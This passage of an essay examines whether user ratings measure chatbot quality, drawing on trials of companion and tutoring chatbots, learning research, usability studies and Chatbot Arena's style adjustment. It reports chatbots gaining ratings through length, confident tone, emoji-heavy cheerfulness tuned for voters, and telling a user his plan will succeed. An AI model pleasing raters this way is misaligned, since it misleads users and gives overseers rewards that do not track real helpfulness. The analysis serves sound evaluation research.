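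These findings matter for the common advice to replace users' ratings with their behaviour, for instance by counting how often they return. Return visits are closer to a measure of wanting than of enjoyment. A company that trained its chatbot to bring people back would gain as much from a user who enjoys it less each week but can't leave it alone as from one who enjoys it more.

The month of conversations also did not measurably improve people's lives. Before and after the trial, people filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection, which the researchers combined into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The friendly chatbots made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) and no clear difference to social health (0.04, from −0.02 to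 0.10). The narrow intervals mean the trial was large enough to detect even a modest benefit. People did feel slightly better immediately after talking to a friendly chatbot, but this effect also shrank over the month.

The conversations about personal matters, which people had found more engaging at first, left them with slightly worse emotional health than the conversations about politics (a difference of 0.06 standard deviations). A comparison with the single-session group suggests that the political conversations helped somewhat and the personal ones had no effect. That comparison was not randomized, so it is only tentative evidence. The month-long study also provides little evidence about people in crisis or the effects of years of use.

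### Which meeting should count

Developers usually train chatbots on ratings that people give after one short exchange. Kirk and colleagues argue that such ratings overestimate how much people will approve of a friendly chatbot later. In their trial, the friendly chatbots were still ahead after twenty sessions, but their lead was nearly three times as large in the first ratings. A developer might accept a small drawback for an 11-point gain in engagement but not for a 4-point gain.

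The first rating may also come before the chatbot has changed how the person judges it. After a month, people with friendly chatbots rated them about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, though the average rating was still nearer to "tool". Their belief that AI systems are conscious was also about 5 points stronger, a change that a single session didn't produce. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the AI people use may partly shape which AI they want later.

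For a response-dependent quality, it makes more sense to match the judging conditions to the use than to wait and trust the last rating. A rater on the twentieth day knows the chatbot better, but she may also be bored or attached, and weeks of conversation may have changed her standards without improving them. A poster at a railway station has a few seconds to please people, so first impressions matter most. A painting for a living room has to keep pleasing people who see it every morning, and a chatbot meant for daily use should be judged by people who have talked to it daily. Wright's conditions for colour don't need to specify the number of looks, because a scarf that looks red at first glance still looks red at the hundredth.

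Developers could test how far a chatbot has shaped its own judges by adapting Cutting's classroom experiment, which showed the same pairs of pictures to students with different histories of exposure. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, each person used only one version of the chatbot, so nobody could say which version they preferred. A further trial could give half the participants a friendly version for a month and the other half a cold one, then let everyone try both. If both groups chose the same version, the preference wouldn't depend on which one they had used first. If each group chose the version it already knew, the choice would mostly reflect that earlier exposure.

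## Lectures and tutoring chatbots: feeling that one understands and understanding

Someone who talks to a friendly chatbot every day knows better than anyone how much she enjoys it, but students who leave a class feeling that they learned a lot can be wrong, and a test can show it. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) compared students' feeling of learning with their test scores in introductory physics courses at Harvard.

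The experiment took two class meetings in the twelfth week of term. The researchers randomly split the students between two rooms. In one room the instructor gave a polished lecture on static equilibrium and solved example problems while the students listened and filled in the answers. In the other, students tried the same problems in small groups while the instructor walked round and helped, and then saw the same solutions. For the next class, on fluids, the rooms swapped methods, so every student experienced both. Both methods used the same slides and handouts. The researchers ran the experiment in two courses, with 149 students in all.

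After each class, students rated their agreement with statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a twelve-question test. The test's author had worked from a list of learning objectives without seeing the teaching materials, and neither instructor had seen the test.

Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active classes than after the lectures, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, an average student after an active class outscored about 68% of students after a lecture, but had a weaker feeling of learning than about 71% of them. Students also said they would prefer all their physics classes to be lectures.

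Deslauriers and colleagues think the smoothness of the lectures misled the students. Of 17 students they interviewed, 15 found the active classes disjointed, and all but one found the lecture easier to follow and more enjoyable. They cite an earlier experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Viewers of the unclear version expected to remember less but remembered just as much.

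The test came straight after class, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage lasted. Students also don't always prefer the lecture. In *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a similar experiment, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. One possible reason is that medical students, who already have a degree, judge their own learning better. This fits a result from Harvard, where students' feelings of learning matched their test scores more closely if they knew more physics beforehand.

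### Explaining how a zipper works

People also overrate their understanding of a subject before anyone teaches it to them. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the belief that one understands how something works in more detail than one does.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step caused the next. They also answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

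People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't account for all of it. In Keil's (2003) example of a helicopter, people seem to think they have something like a detailed annotated drawing in their heads, but their understanding is much coarser.

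One explanation is that people answer an easier question than the one the researchers asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect it, not how short-range radio works. A person who can use a zipper may therefore rate her understanding of it highly. This makes the illusion a little less striking, because part of the drop in her rating may come from reading the question differently the second time.

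### Why the feeling ends inquiry

The philosopher J. D. Trout (2002) argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that even in science, the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. Doctors who blamed melancholy on black bile presumably felt that they understood the illness, but their explanation was wrong.

Trout traces much of the feeling of understanding to two biases, overconfidence and hindsight. In a 1977 study of overconfidence, people who gave 100-to-1 odds that they were right were right only 73% of the time. To study hindsight, psychologists asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Three to six months after the trips, 84% of them remembered their forecasts as closer to the events than they had been. Because people usually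 explain events after they happen, an explanation can make an event seem inevitable even if no one could have used it to predict the event.

Trout thinks an explanation is good because it is accurate. The feeling of understanding seems to track the truth only when someone already has an accurate theory, and he doubts that it adds anything even then.

Nguyen's *The seductions of clarity* explains why people rely on the feeling that they understand. Nobody has time to investigate every question fully, so people need a rough sign that they have thought enough. They keep thinking while they are confused and stop when things feel clear. Nguyen considers this habit reasonable, but it gives anyone who wants to spread a false idea a reason to make it feel clear, since people may then stop before they find the flaw. The idea's inventor can choose whatever feels clearest, while an honest teacher also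 has to get things right.

Nguyen adds that nobody has to intend the harm. An excellent pastry shop is a bad environment for someone trying to eat healthily, whatever the baker's motives. A chatbot trained on ratings of clarity could be a similar hazard, since it can raise its score just by making people feel they understand. Nguyen offers his account as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing.

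### What the feeling might still contribute

In *Making sense of understanding* (2004), the philosopher of science Henk de Regt accuses Trout of treating understanding as irrelevant to knowledge, or even dangerous. *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* replies that de Regt misinterprets Trout, who was criticizing the feeling of understanding and allowed that genuine understanding is valuable. The two philosophers may be closer than they seem. According to *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions.

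Still, understanding arguably involves some kind of grasp. Nguyen cites the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, who holds that to understand something is to be aware of how the information about it fits together. A student who has memorised every line of a proof but doesn't see why one line leads to the next knows the proof without understanding it.

Trout's examples of learning without awareness don't refute this. In one line of research, people recognised words more quickly in voices they had heard in earlier sessions, though they hadn't noticed themselves learning the voices. He calls this a form of understanding, but most people would call it recognition, since the listeners couldn't have explained anything about the voices.

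A person can also be wrong about whether she sees how things fit together. In the zipper experiment, a participant can hardly be mistaken that the mechanism *feels* clear to her, but she finds out whether she understands it when she tries to write down the steps. This is evidence against the claim by Zagzebski, another philosopher Nguyen cites, that people always know when they understand, as Ann always knows when she is in pain.

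### An ability, not an approval

The quality of an explanation depends partly on its audience. An account of the tides that uses calculus may be excellent for a physics student and useless for a ten-year-old. Judging an explanation, like judging a joke, requires considering how suitable people would respond to it. But the response that matters is gaining a new ability, and people can be wrong about whether they have gained it.

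Let e be an explanation, and suppose we have a set of problems that someone who understands the subject could solve. We can measure what the explanation teaches as

G(e) = P(solves the problems after e) − P(solves them without e),

where P is the probability for a learner of the intended kind. The approval it receives, A(e), is a separate quantity. If every reader calls the explanation clear and none of them can solve anything new afterwards, then A(e) is high and G(e) is zero.

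G measures good teaching only if the problems are also about how the world works and the expected answers are true. A medieval student could have passed every test on black bile, even though the theory was false. Trout's view includes the requirement that the answers be true, and a test of ability doesn't replace it.

This also affects how to think about changing the judges. A year of puns changed the subscribers' taste, and it was hard to say whether the change was an improvement. A teacher is supposed to change her students, so the change itself is no objection, and one can ask whether they can now do something they couldn't do before.

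### A test that reverses the rating

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to explain why a positive medical test is often a false alarm. A disease affects 1% of people. The test catches 90% of those who have it, but also gives a positive result to 9% of those who don't. Of 1,000 people, ten have the disease and nine of them test positive, along with about 89 healthy people, so only about 9% of those who test positive are ill.

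The developer tries two explanations on 100 learners each. The smooth one states the formula, puts in the numbers and gives the answer. In the demanding one, learners guess the answer, then count the 1,000 people before seeing the solution. Another 100 learners get no explanation. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Smooth | Demanding | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That was clear", out of 5 | 4.6 | 3.8 | not asked |
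| Same problem with new numbers, same day | 85% | 80% | 30% |
| Problem about an airport bag scanner, a week later | 35% | 60% | 25% |

The smooth explanation scores higher on satisfaction and on the same-day problem, because learners can repeat steps they have just seen. A week later many have forgotten the steps, and the scanner problem doesn't mention a disease, so they have to notice that it has the same structure as the earlier one. On the scanner problem, the smooth explanation is worth 10 points and the demanding one 35.

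If the developer shows both explanations to raters and 75% prefer the smooth one, training on their choices will make the chatbot produce more explanations like it.

Ratings are quicker to collect, though. A rater can compare two explanations in a few minutes, while a delayed test takes a week and yields one right or wrong answer per learner for each problem. With 100 learners in each group, a gap of 25 points is easy to detect, but a gap of five could easily be chance.

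### Trials of chatbots as tutors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some students practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions, and some with only their usual materials. Compared with the last group, practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hints. On an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had received hints scored about the same.

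Students who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't realize they had done worse, and those who had received hints wrongly thought they had done better. Both groups had seen themselves solve more problems, which is usually a sign of learning.

A newer experiment had more favourable results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

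Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher than the others, who averaged 50.0%. The essays they wrote without help in the second session were also 0.24 standard deviations better. The instructions may explain some of the difference from the Turkish students. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn and that their performance would affect their pay, and students most often asked ChatGPT to explain a concept.

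How students used the chatbot seemed to matter. Gains lasted for those who mostly used it as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. But only 9% of the AI users were in the second group, probably fewer than ten people, and students chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison isn't randomised. Contractor and Reyes also cite a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a programming library with AI did substantially worse on a later test without it.

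At the end of their study, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed their scores, or would have changed them. On average, students who had used AI gave estimates close to the measured effect, while those who hadn't used it overestimated the effect. So chatbot users don't always overrate what they learn. But these students had sat two tests without AI before they answered, which most people who rate a chatbot have not done.

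Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, found a wider gap. They had 85 people do two learning tasks with either a standard chatbot or a system designed to make them think harder. People reported high understanding with the standard chatbot but learned the least. Guided hints produced the largest gains without a matching rise in frustration. Perceived and actual understanding were closest when people worked with "future-self explanations", which also took more mental effort.

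Measuring too early can also make a chatbot look better than it is. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared links, a fixed text and a chatbot as ways of correcting misinformation in three countries. The chatbot produced the largest immediate improvement in telling true claims from false ones. A week later, its advantage had shrunk in two of the countries. In India, its advantage shrank by a similar amount on claims the chatbot had never discussed, so people hadn't learned a general skill from the chatbot.

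Developers also cannot avoid the problem by measuring how long people keep talking. In *Search or Chat?* (2026), 194 people read up on debated topics with a chatbot or a search engine. The chatbot users spent longer with their tool, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they learned. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) found that longer conversations about politics were associated with larger gains in knowledge only among people with high confidence in their ability to understand and influence politics (political efficacy).

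### When "that was clear" may still count

A developer can reasonably use the rating to choose between explanations that teach equally well. In the experiment with the fluent and unclear lecturers, viewers remembered the same amount, so they could have chosen the pleasanter video without learning less. For someone reading about black holes for fun, feeling that she understands is much of what she wants, though the article should still be true. People may also prefer software that slows them down or a chatbot that agrees with them, and how much this matters depends on what they use it for.

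The rating is also better evidence if the rater has tried to use the explanation. A developer could ask her to explain the idea in her own words, or solve a new problem, before she rates the explanation's clarity. Rozenblit and Keil's participants lowered their ratings of their own understanding after doing something similar. Experts can check whether an explanation is accurate, but they may find a passage clear that a beginner couldn't follow.

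Even a rating that works well beforehand can lose its value once developers train on it. Nguyen cites an argument by Reber and Unkelbach that ease of thinking is a good guide to truth when people meet more true claims than false ones. The feeling must also accompany true explanations more often than false ones. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's explanations are correct, and that readers find 70% of the correct ones clear but only 30% of the incorrect ones. The chance that a clear explanation is correct is then

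(0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 90%.

Now suppose training for clarity makes readers find 95% of both correct and incorrect explanations clear. A clear explanation is then correct 80% of the time, the same rate as for the chatbot's explanations overall. Readers may sincerely feel that they understand, but that feeling no longer helps them tell which explanations to trust.

Deslauriers and colleagues instead changed what students thought of the feeling of understanding. Near the start of a physics course that used active teaching, the instructor spent 20 minutes explaining why a smooth lecture can mislead students about how much they have learned and why effort can be a sign of learning. By the end of the semester, over 65% of the students said their view of active learning had improved. A persuasive instructor could probably have won students over to a useless method in the same way,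 so a developer who teaches raters to value harder explanations would also need to test what people learn from them.

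## Software interfaces and chatbot answers: which parts of helpfulness are taste

A test can show that a student who feels she has learned is mistaken, but most people who ask a chatbot for something aren't trying to learn. They want an email written or a spreadsheet fixed, and they judge the answer by whether it helped. A user can be wrong about some parts of helpfulness, such as whether a formula adds up the right cells, while other parts, such as whether the reply is too chatty, seem to be up to her. Software designers faced the same mixture long before chatbots, and they have measured how closely people's liking for a tool is related to how well they use it.

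### The three parts of usability

*Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (ISO, 2018), the standard that most designers cite, divides usability into effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely people achieve their goals with a product. Efficiency is how much time, effort or money they use to achieve them. Satisfaction is how well their physical, mental and emotional reactions match what they need and expect.

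Suppose a traveller wants a ticket to Newport in Essex, but a ticket machine sells her one to Newport in Wales. She may walk away pleased, but she will learn at the ticket barrier that the machine wasn't effective. She may also think she spent one minute at the machine when a clock would show three. If she found the machine pleasant to use, though, nobody can correct her about that.

ISO treats usability as an outcome of use, not as an attribute of the product, so a designer has to specify the users, their goals and the circumstances. An accounting program full of keyboard shortcuts may be highly usable for someone who works in it all day and useless to an occasional user. Effectiveness therefore depends on the user but not on her opinion, and she can be wrong about it, just as a customer can be wrong in the shop about whether a shoe fits her.

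On this definition, even satisfaction depends on more than feeling, because people can misjudge what they need. The standard also lists harm from use as a separate outcome, including harm to people other than the user. An app that lets a driver send messages at the wheel could score well on all three parts of usability and still endanger others on the road.

### Do people prefer what works for them?

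In *Measuring usability* (1994), Nielsen and Levy compared how much users liked a system with how well they could use it, across 57 published studies. In about three-quarters of the cases, users preferred the interface with which they performed better, so a designer cannot always find the interface people use best by asking which one they prefer.

A quarter is a lot of exceptions, and Bailey had already warned about them in 1993. He argued that people can perform well with a system they dislike and badly with one they like, and he reported two studies in which designers' interface preferences did not match how well users performed.

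*Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) uses 73 datasets, obtained by requesting raw data from 386 studies. The correlation was 0.247 between effectiveness and efficiency, 0.196 between efficiency and satisfaction, and 0.164 between effectiveness and satisfaction. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.164 means that a user with above-average satisfaction has about a 55% chance of above-average effectiveness. A designer therefore learns little from a user's satisfaction about whether she got the task right. Most requests did not yield usable data, so the sample may be unrepresentative, but it would have to be very unusual to hide a strong relationship.

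The two results are compatible because they concern different comparisons. Nielsen and Levy asked which interface a group preferred and which it performed better with. Hornbæk and Law calculated correlations at the most detailed level the data allowed, often for each person's attempt at each task. Individual quirks cancel out in a group average, so a group can prefer the better tool even when one person's satisfaction is a poor guide to their own success. Similarly, thousands of ratings might correctly identify the more useful of two chatbots, even though a single thumbs-up is weak evidence that an answer was right.

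### How Google measured changes in its users

Most interface tests last a few weeks, and users may change during the test or afterwards. A team at Google studied this with ads on Google's search page. When people see many poor ads, they stop looking at ads, which the team called ads blindness. When the ads are good, people become more willing to click, which the team called sightedness.

Comparing clicks on two versions of a page can't by itself show how the page changes its users, because a difference in clicks could come from the versions or from changes in the users. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to separate these effects. One is to show version A to one random group and version B to another for several months, then show both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from how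 the earlier versions changed the users.

That result is available only after the trial ends. To follow the change as it happened, the team ran another experiment. Each day it took a new group of users from a large pool that normally saw version A, showed them version B for that day, and compared them with the people who had been seeing B all along. Both groups saw the same page on the same day and differed only in what they had seen before.

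The team tracked ten changes to the ad system in this way. In each case the users' willingness to click moved towards a new level and settled there, roughly along the curve

change after t days = L(1 − e^(−rt)),

where L is the final change and r is the speed of learning, which was about the same in all ten cases. With an invented r of 0.02 per day, a two-week test would catch 24% of the final change and a three-month test 83%. A company that ran only the short test would badly underestimate how far it was changing its users.

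Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked drove the changes. They measured quality by the relevance of the ad and the quality of the page it linked to. Google then reduced the number of ads on its mobile search page by about 50% over two years, which they report was good for users and for the business. They worked for Google's ads group, so this is the company's own account. They also found changes to the look of the page much harder to predict than changes in ad quality.

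Here the users changed because they had learned something true about the ads. Their later clicks were better informed than their early ones, just as a wine taster's verdict is better informed after she notices a taste of iron. The team could distinguish learning from habit only because it had a measure of ad quality that didn't come from the clicks.

Chatbot developers could run a trial that gives one group a friendly assistant and another a cold one, and each day have new raters from the cold group try the friendly one. Comparing their ratings with those of its regular users would show how quickly the friendly assistant was changing the people who judge it.

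### Which parts of an answer can a user be wrong about?

Developers often say they want an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a survey of 95 papers, Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023) argue that people agree on such words because the words are vague enough for everyone to fill in their own meaning. Helpfulness is easier to discuss when split into parts. For each part, one can ask whether the user could be wrong about it and what would show that she was.

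| Part of the answer | Can the user be wrong about it? | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Yes | A calculation, a reliable source, running the code |
| Completeness | Yes, because she may not know what is missing | Someone who knows the subject |
| Safety | Yes, and someone else may bear the harm | Expert review, records of accidents |
| Length | Partly | Her success and the time she spent |
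| Format | Partly | Whether the spreadsheet accepts the table |
| Tone | Hardly, if the text is for her | The recipient, if she will send it on |
| Warmth | Not about how it feels now | Asking her again after a month |
| Humour | Not about whether it amused her | The guests, if it is for a wedding speech |

The quality of tone and humour depends on how people respond, but the user isn't always the right judge. If she asks for a toast, the guests' laughter matters more than hers. If she asks for a letter to a landlord, the landlord's reaction matters. She may have a good idea of how they will respond, but her approval is only evidence of their responses.

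The rows also overlap more than they appear to in a table. Kirk and colleagues give the example of references in an answer. Anyone can check whether a claim has a reference, but readers differ in how much a reference increases their trust in the answer. A list of sources can therefore make an answer look more correct to some users and only longer to others.

### Length, directness and detail

The length of an answer is mostly a matter of taste when someone is chatting about films, but less so when they need instructions. Suppose Maya asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, and one assistant answers in 60 words and another in 400. At 200 words a minute, the short answer takes her about 20 seconds to read and the long one two minutes. If both leave her with a clean kettle, the long answer took about 100 seconds more for the same result. If the short one leaves out how much vinegar to use,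 she has to ask again or guess.

An answer's length affects its effectiveness and efficiency, and Maya can misjudge both. When she compares the answers side by side before touching the kettle, the long one may look more thorough just because it is longer. The best evidence is how well people do when they follow each answer. If they do equally well and still prefer the long one after the extra reading, that preference is taste, and nobody has grounds to correct it.

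Developers can easily reward length by accident when they train chatbots. In *A Long Way to Go*, Prasann Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that longer answers accounted for much of the apparent gain in helpfulness from RLHF, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of that gain. They measured helpfulness largely with a model that imitated human preferences, which may also have scored longer answers too highly.

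Directness is a matter of taste only if the reader gets the same message either way. Suppose Tom shows an assistant his plan for a café, and the figures imply that it will run out of money in six months. That implication is a matter of fact, but the assistant can say "this won't work as it stands" or start by praising the location, as long as Tom ends up knowing about the six months. A developer can test this by asking people what the assistant concluded. If 95% of those who read the blunt version understand that the plan fails, but only 60% of those who read the gentle version do, the gentle version has changed the message. If both groups understand equally well, the assistant can use whichever version Tom prefers.

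A similar test for detail is whether leaving it out would change what a sensible reader does. A warning not to mix the vinegar with bleach passes, so it belongs to completeness, and Maya's impatience with it doesn't count against it. The history of the electric kettle doesn't pass, so including it depends on whether she enjoys that sort of thing. The result varies with what the reader already knows, which she may overestimate, as people overestimated their understanding of zippers.

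How helpful an answer is depends on the user's purpose, which is hers to choose, so a developer shouldn't decide that everyone needs short answers. But she can still be wrong about how well an answer serves that purpose. Maya decides whether she wants a clean kettle, but she can be mistaken about whether an answer will help her get one. The distinction between choosing a goal and judging whether an answer serves it is weakest when she can't state the goal or it changes as she reads, as when she is exploring an idea for a novel. There may then be nothing to check her reaction against, and a developer has little choice but to rely on it.

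### How chatbot votes become ratings

The best-known attempt to measure chatbots by public approval began in 2023 at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for neither. The site then shows which models they were. The operators turn the votes into ratings with the same kind of S-shaped function that reward models use. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

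P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If model A leads model B by 100 points, A is expected to win 64% of the votes between them. The operators choose the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes, so two models can be ranked even if few visitors compared them directly.

A vote covers every row of the table at once. The visitor asked the question, so she often knows what she wants, but she may have asked precisely because she doesn't know the answer. To find out how much presentation mattered, the operators published an analysis in August 2024 that added style to the formula. Write s for a measure of style, such as length or the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The chance that A wins then depends on

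R_A − R_B + c(s_A − s_B),

where the data determine c. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, which is a lead of about 70 points. If A's answers are usually longer, and A wins only half the votes when the lengths match, the new formula credits all 70 points to length and rates the models equal.

Length had the largest effect of the style features. After the adjustment, the smaller models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose. Presentation had evidently raised some models above others whose answers were better in other respects.

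The adjustment can't separate padding from completeness, since both add words. If a longer answer wins because it contains something the short one left out, the formula will attribute that win to style. The unadjusted ranking isn't necessarily wrong, either. If voters like headings and lose nothing by them, a ranking that leaves out the effect of headings leaves out something voters value. The two rankings together are more informative than either alone, because a large gap between a model's positions in them shows that its standing depends heavily on presentation.

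### The Llama 4 episode and its aftermath

In April 2025 Meta released the Llama 4 family of models and announced that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the site, placing it second. The downloadable version was different. The site's operators said that Meta's interpretation of their policy did not match what they expected, and released more than 2,000 of the votes. The experimental version's answers were often long, cheerful and full of emoji. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the operators added it.

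Meta had tuned one model to please voters, and voters liked it. Nothing suggests that they misreported their preferences. But it would have been a mistake to treat that model's score as a measure of how well the model available to the public reasons or writes code.

Shivalika Singh and colleagues described another way to raise a score in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the Llama 4 release, and that companies could choose which results to publish. If a company tests 27 equally good versions, and each rating is off by a random amount, typically 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper.

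The site has since become a company, now called Arena, and investors valued it at about $1.7 billion in January 2026. Its main text ranking now adjusts for style by default, and the company runs separate rankings for tasks such as web development and image generation. Narrower rankings help because a visitor can at least see whether a web page works. But the site still cannot distinguish a voter who chose the better legal advice from one who chose the advice that sounded more confident.

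### Why raters choose as they do

Paid annotators, unlike casual voters, work under instructions, but a survey by Kirk and colleagues found that they often disagreed even where researchers had written strict guidelines to prevent it. In most of the papers surveyed, fewer than 100 people guided or evaluated the model, and in one, 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback. The raters were overwhelmingly English speakers in the United States, aged 25 to 34 and with a master's degree, though only nine of the 50 papers on large models documented their workforce well. The survey covers papers only up to early 2023, and larger companies may have widened their pools since.

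Style can also affect whether raters notice factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had models write answers that varied in assertiveness, and asked people to mark the errors. People were less likely to notice factual errors when the wording was assertive. So asking raters about accuracy separately does not guarantee that tone won't affect their answers.

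In *Diverging Preferences*, Michael Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted the cases where annotators disagreed. Some annotators had made mistakes. In other cases the request was ambiguous, or the annotators wanted different styles or differed over whether the assistant should have refused. They concluded that most disagreements were not random noise, though standard reward models treat them that way.

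When raters disagree about a chatbot's answer, the remedy depends on the cause, which averaging their ratings ignores. If someone asks for "a summary of Mercury", one rater may expect the planet and another the metal, and a good assistant would ask which. If raters disagree over a bulleted list, the developers should record the disagreement. If they disagree over the boiling point of mercury, someone should look it up.

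Some researchers have tried to make the question itself more specific. Kirk and colleagues cite two projects that asked how good a summary was for its length. They suggest that if "good" is subjective, the question should also say for whom. The answer would then describe how good the summary is for a particular reader, much as ISO's definition of usability already refers to specified users.

### Three jobs an annotator might be doing

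When a rater prefers a friendly reply, she could be applying the developer's policy, reporting what users like, or exercising a right to decide how the system should talk. Coyne calls these roles extension, evidence and authority. He argues that developers rarely say which role they have in mind, though it affects everything they do with her ratings.

An annotator who works by *extension* judges as the designers would if they had time to read every answer. If the designers think she got a case wrong, they can overrule her. An annotator who gives *evidence* supplies information that the designers lack, so ignoring her would be irrational even when they disagree. Her evidence may be about a fact or about what a community thinks. An annotator with *authority* gives the designers a reason to act because of who she is, much as a member of a jury or parliament does. She doesn't have to be right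 for her decision to count. Coyne thinks no single annotator has this authority, but a random or representative group might, if the designers agree to be bound by it.

| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | What fits company policy | Compare with the designers' own answers | One verdict per case |
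| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | What is true, given what they know | See whether they agree with one another | Usually one verdict per case |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | What people there would think | Don't expect agreement | Record the share on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | What the system should be allowed to do | Don't expect agreement | By a fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

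Raters' judgments on factual questions can be combined into a single verdict because a majority can be more accurate than any one rater. If five raters each have a 70% chance of spotting the wrong dose of a medicine, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if a confident tone has cut each rater's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, and adding more raters will lower that further. It therefore matters more that the raters know about medicines than that there are many of them.

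Tone is a matter of taste. If 60% of raters prefer a friendly reply and a developer removes the other 40% for disagreeing, the developer loses evidence that users want different tones.

Coyne finds these roles mixed up in well-known projects. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, which fits the extension role. Yet they also told annotators to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without making clear whether to apply the company's view, their own or the public's. Annotators will guess differently, so the ratings become a mixture. Anthropic's researchers let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which fits the evidence role, but also discussed hard cases with them in a chat channel.

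He thinks the worst error is to claim one role in public and use another in practice. A company might say that representatives of the public chose its chatbot's limits, when it had selected people who agreed with it. It would then seem to have handed over a responsibility it still holds.

### Splitting the ratings

Coyne advises splitting the ratings by quality, which means choosing a role for the raters on each one. On factual accuracy they provide evidence about facts, and on offensiveness they provide evidence about a community's standards. He thinks they should act as an authority on whether a chatbot should take sides on a disputed election, even though who won is a fact, because the question is also about when a system should refuse to answer. On style they can act as an extension of the company, since no fact settles it and the company has property rights in how its product talks.

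Coyne's argument about style explains who may decide, but having the right to decide doesn't make the result good. A restaurant owner may put what she likes on the menu, but the diners still determine whether the soup pleases them. Coyne partly allows for this when he says annotators may know customers' preferences better than designers do. On a response-dependent view, that is the main reason to ask annotators, and the company's rights only limit how far it must follow their answers.

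The developer still has to combine separate ratings, because it is training one assistant. Suppose a model scores two answers from 0 to 10 on accuracy and charm. The first gets 9 for accuracy and 4 for charm, and the second gets 6 and 9. If accuracy counts for two-thirds of the total, the first answer wins 7.3 to 7.0. If it counts for half, the second wins 7.5 to 6.5. Coyne points out that a single overall rating hides such a weighting, and raises the question of whether designers, experts or the public should set the weights.

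There is a good case for requiring an assistant's answers to meet minimum standards of accuracy and safety, and using taste only to choose among those that do. An answer that gives the wrong dose would then be rejected, however charming it was. The rule is too crude for completeness, because a user may sensibly accept a small omission in exchange for a much shorter answer. It also requires a measure of accuracy that doesn't rely on the reactions used to measure charm. Using different raters would help. For example, a pharmacist could check only the bare claims while a group of users judges the finished reply.

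### Giving each user what she likes

When people's tastes differ and nobody is mistaken, it seems natural to give them different answers instead of looking for one best answer. Suppose half of an assistant's users like replies of about 50 words and half like about 400. A model trained on the average may write replies of about 225 words, which suit neither half. A setting for short or long replies would solve this in a few seconds, and users would know what they had chosen.

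An assistant can also learn its user's taste from her ratings and behavior, so she doesn't have to describe preferences she may never have put into words. But this evidence doesn't show which rows of the table she is reacting to. If Tom gives low ratings whenever the assistant finds fault with his café, it may learn that he likes gentle wording, or it may just as easily learn that he likes to hear that the café will succeed. Acting on either lesson raises his ratings, but only the preference for gentle wording is a matter of taste.

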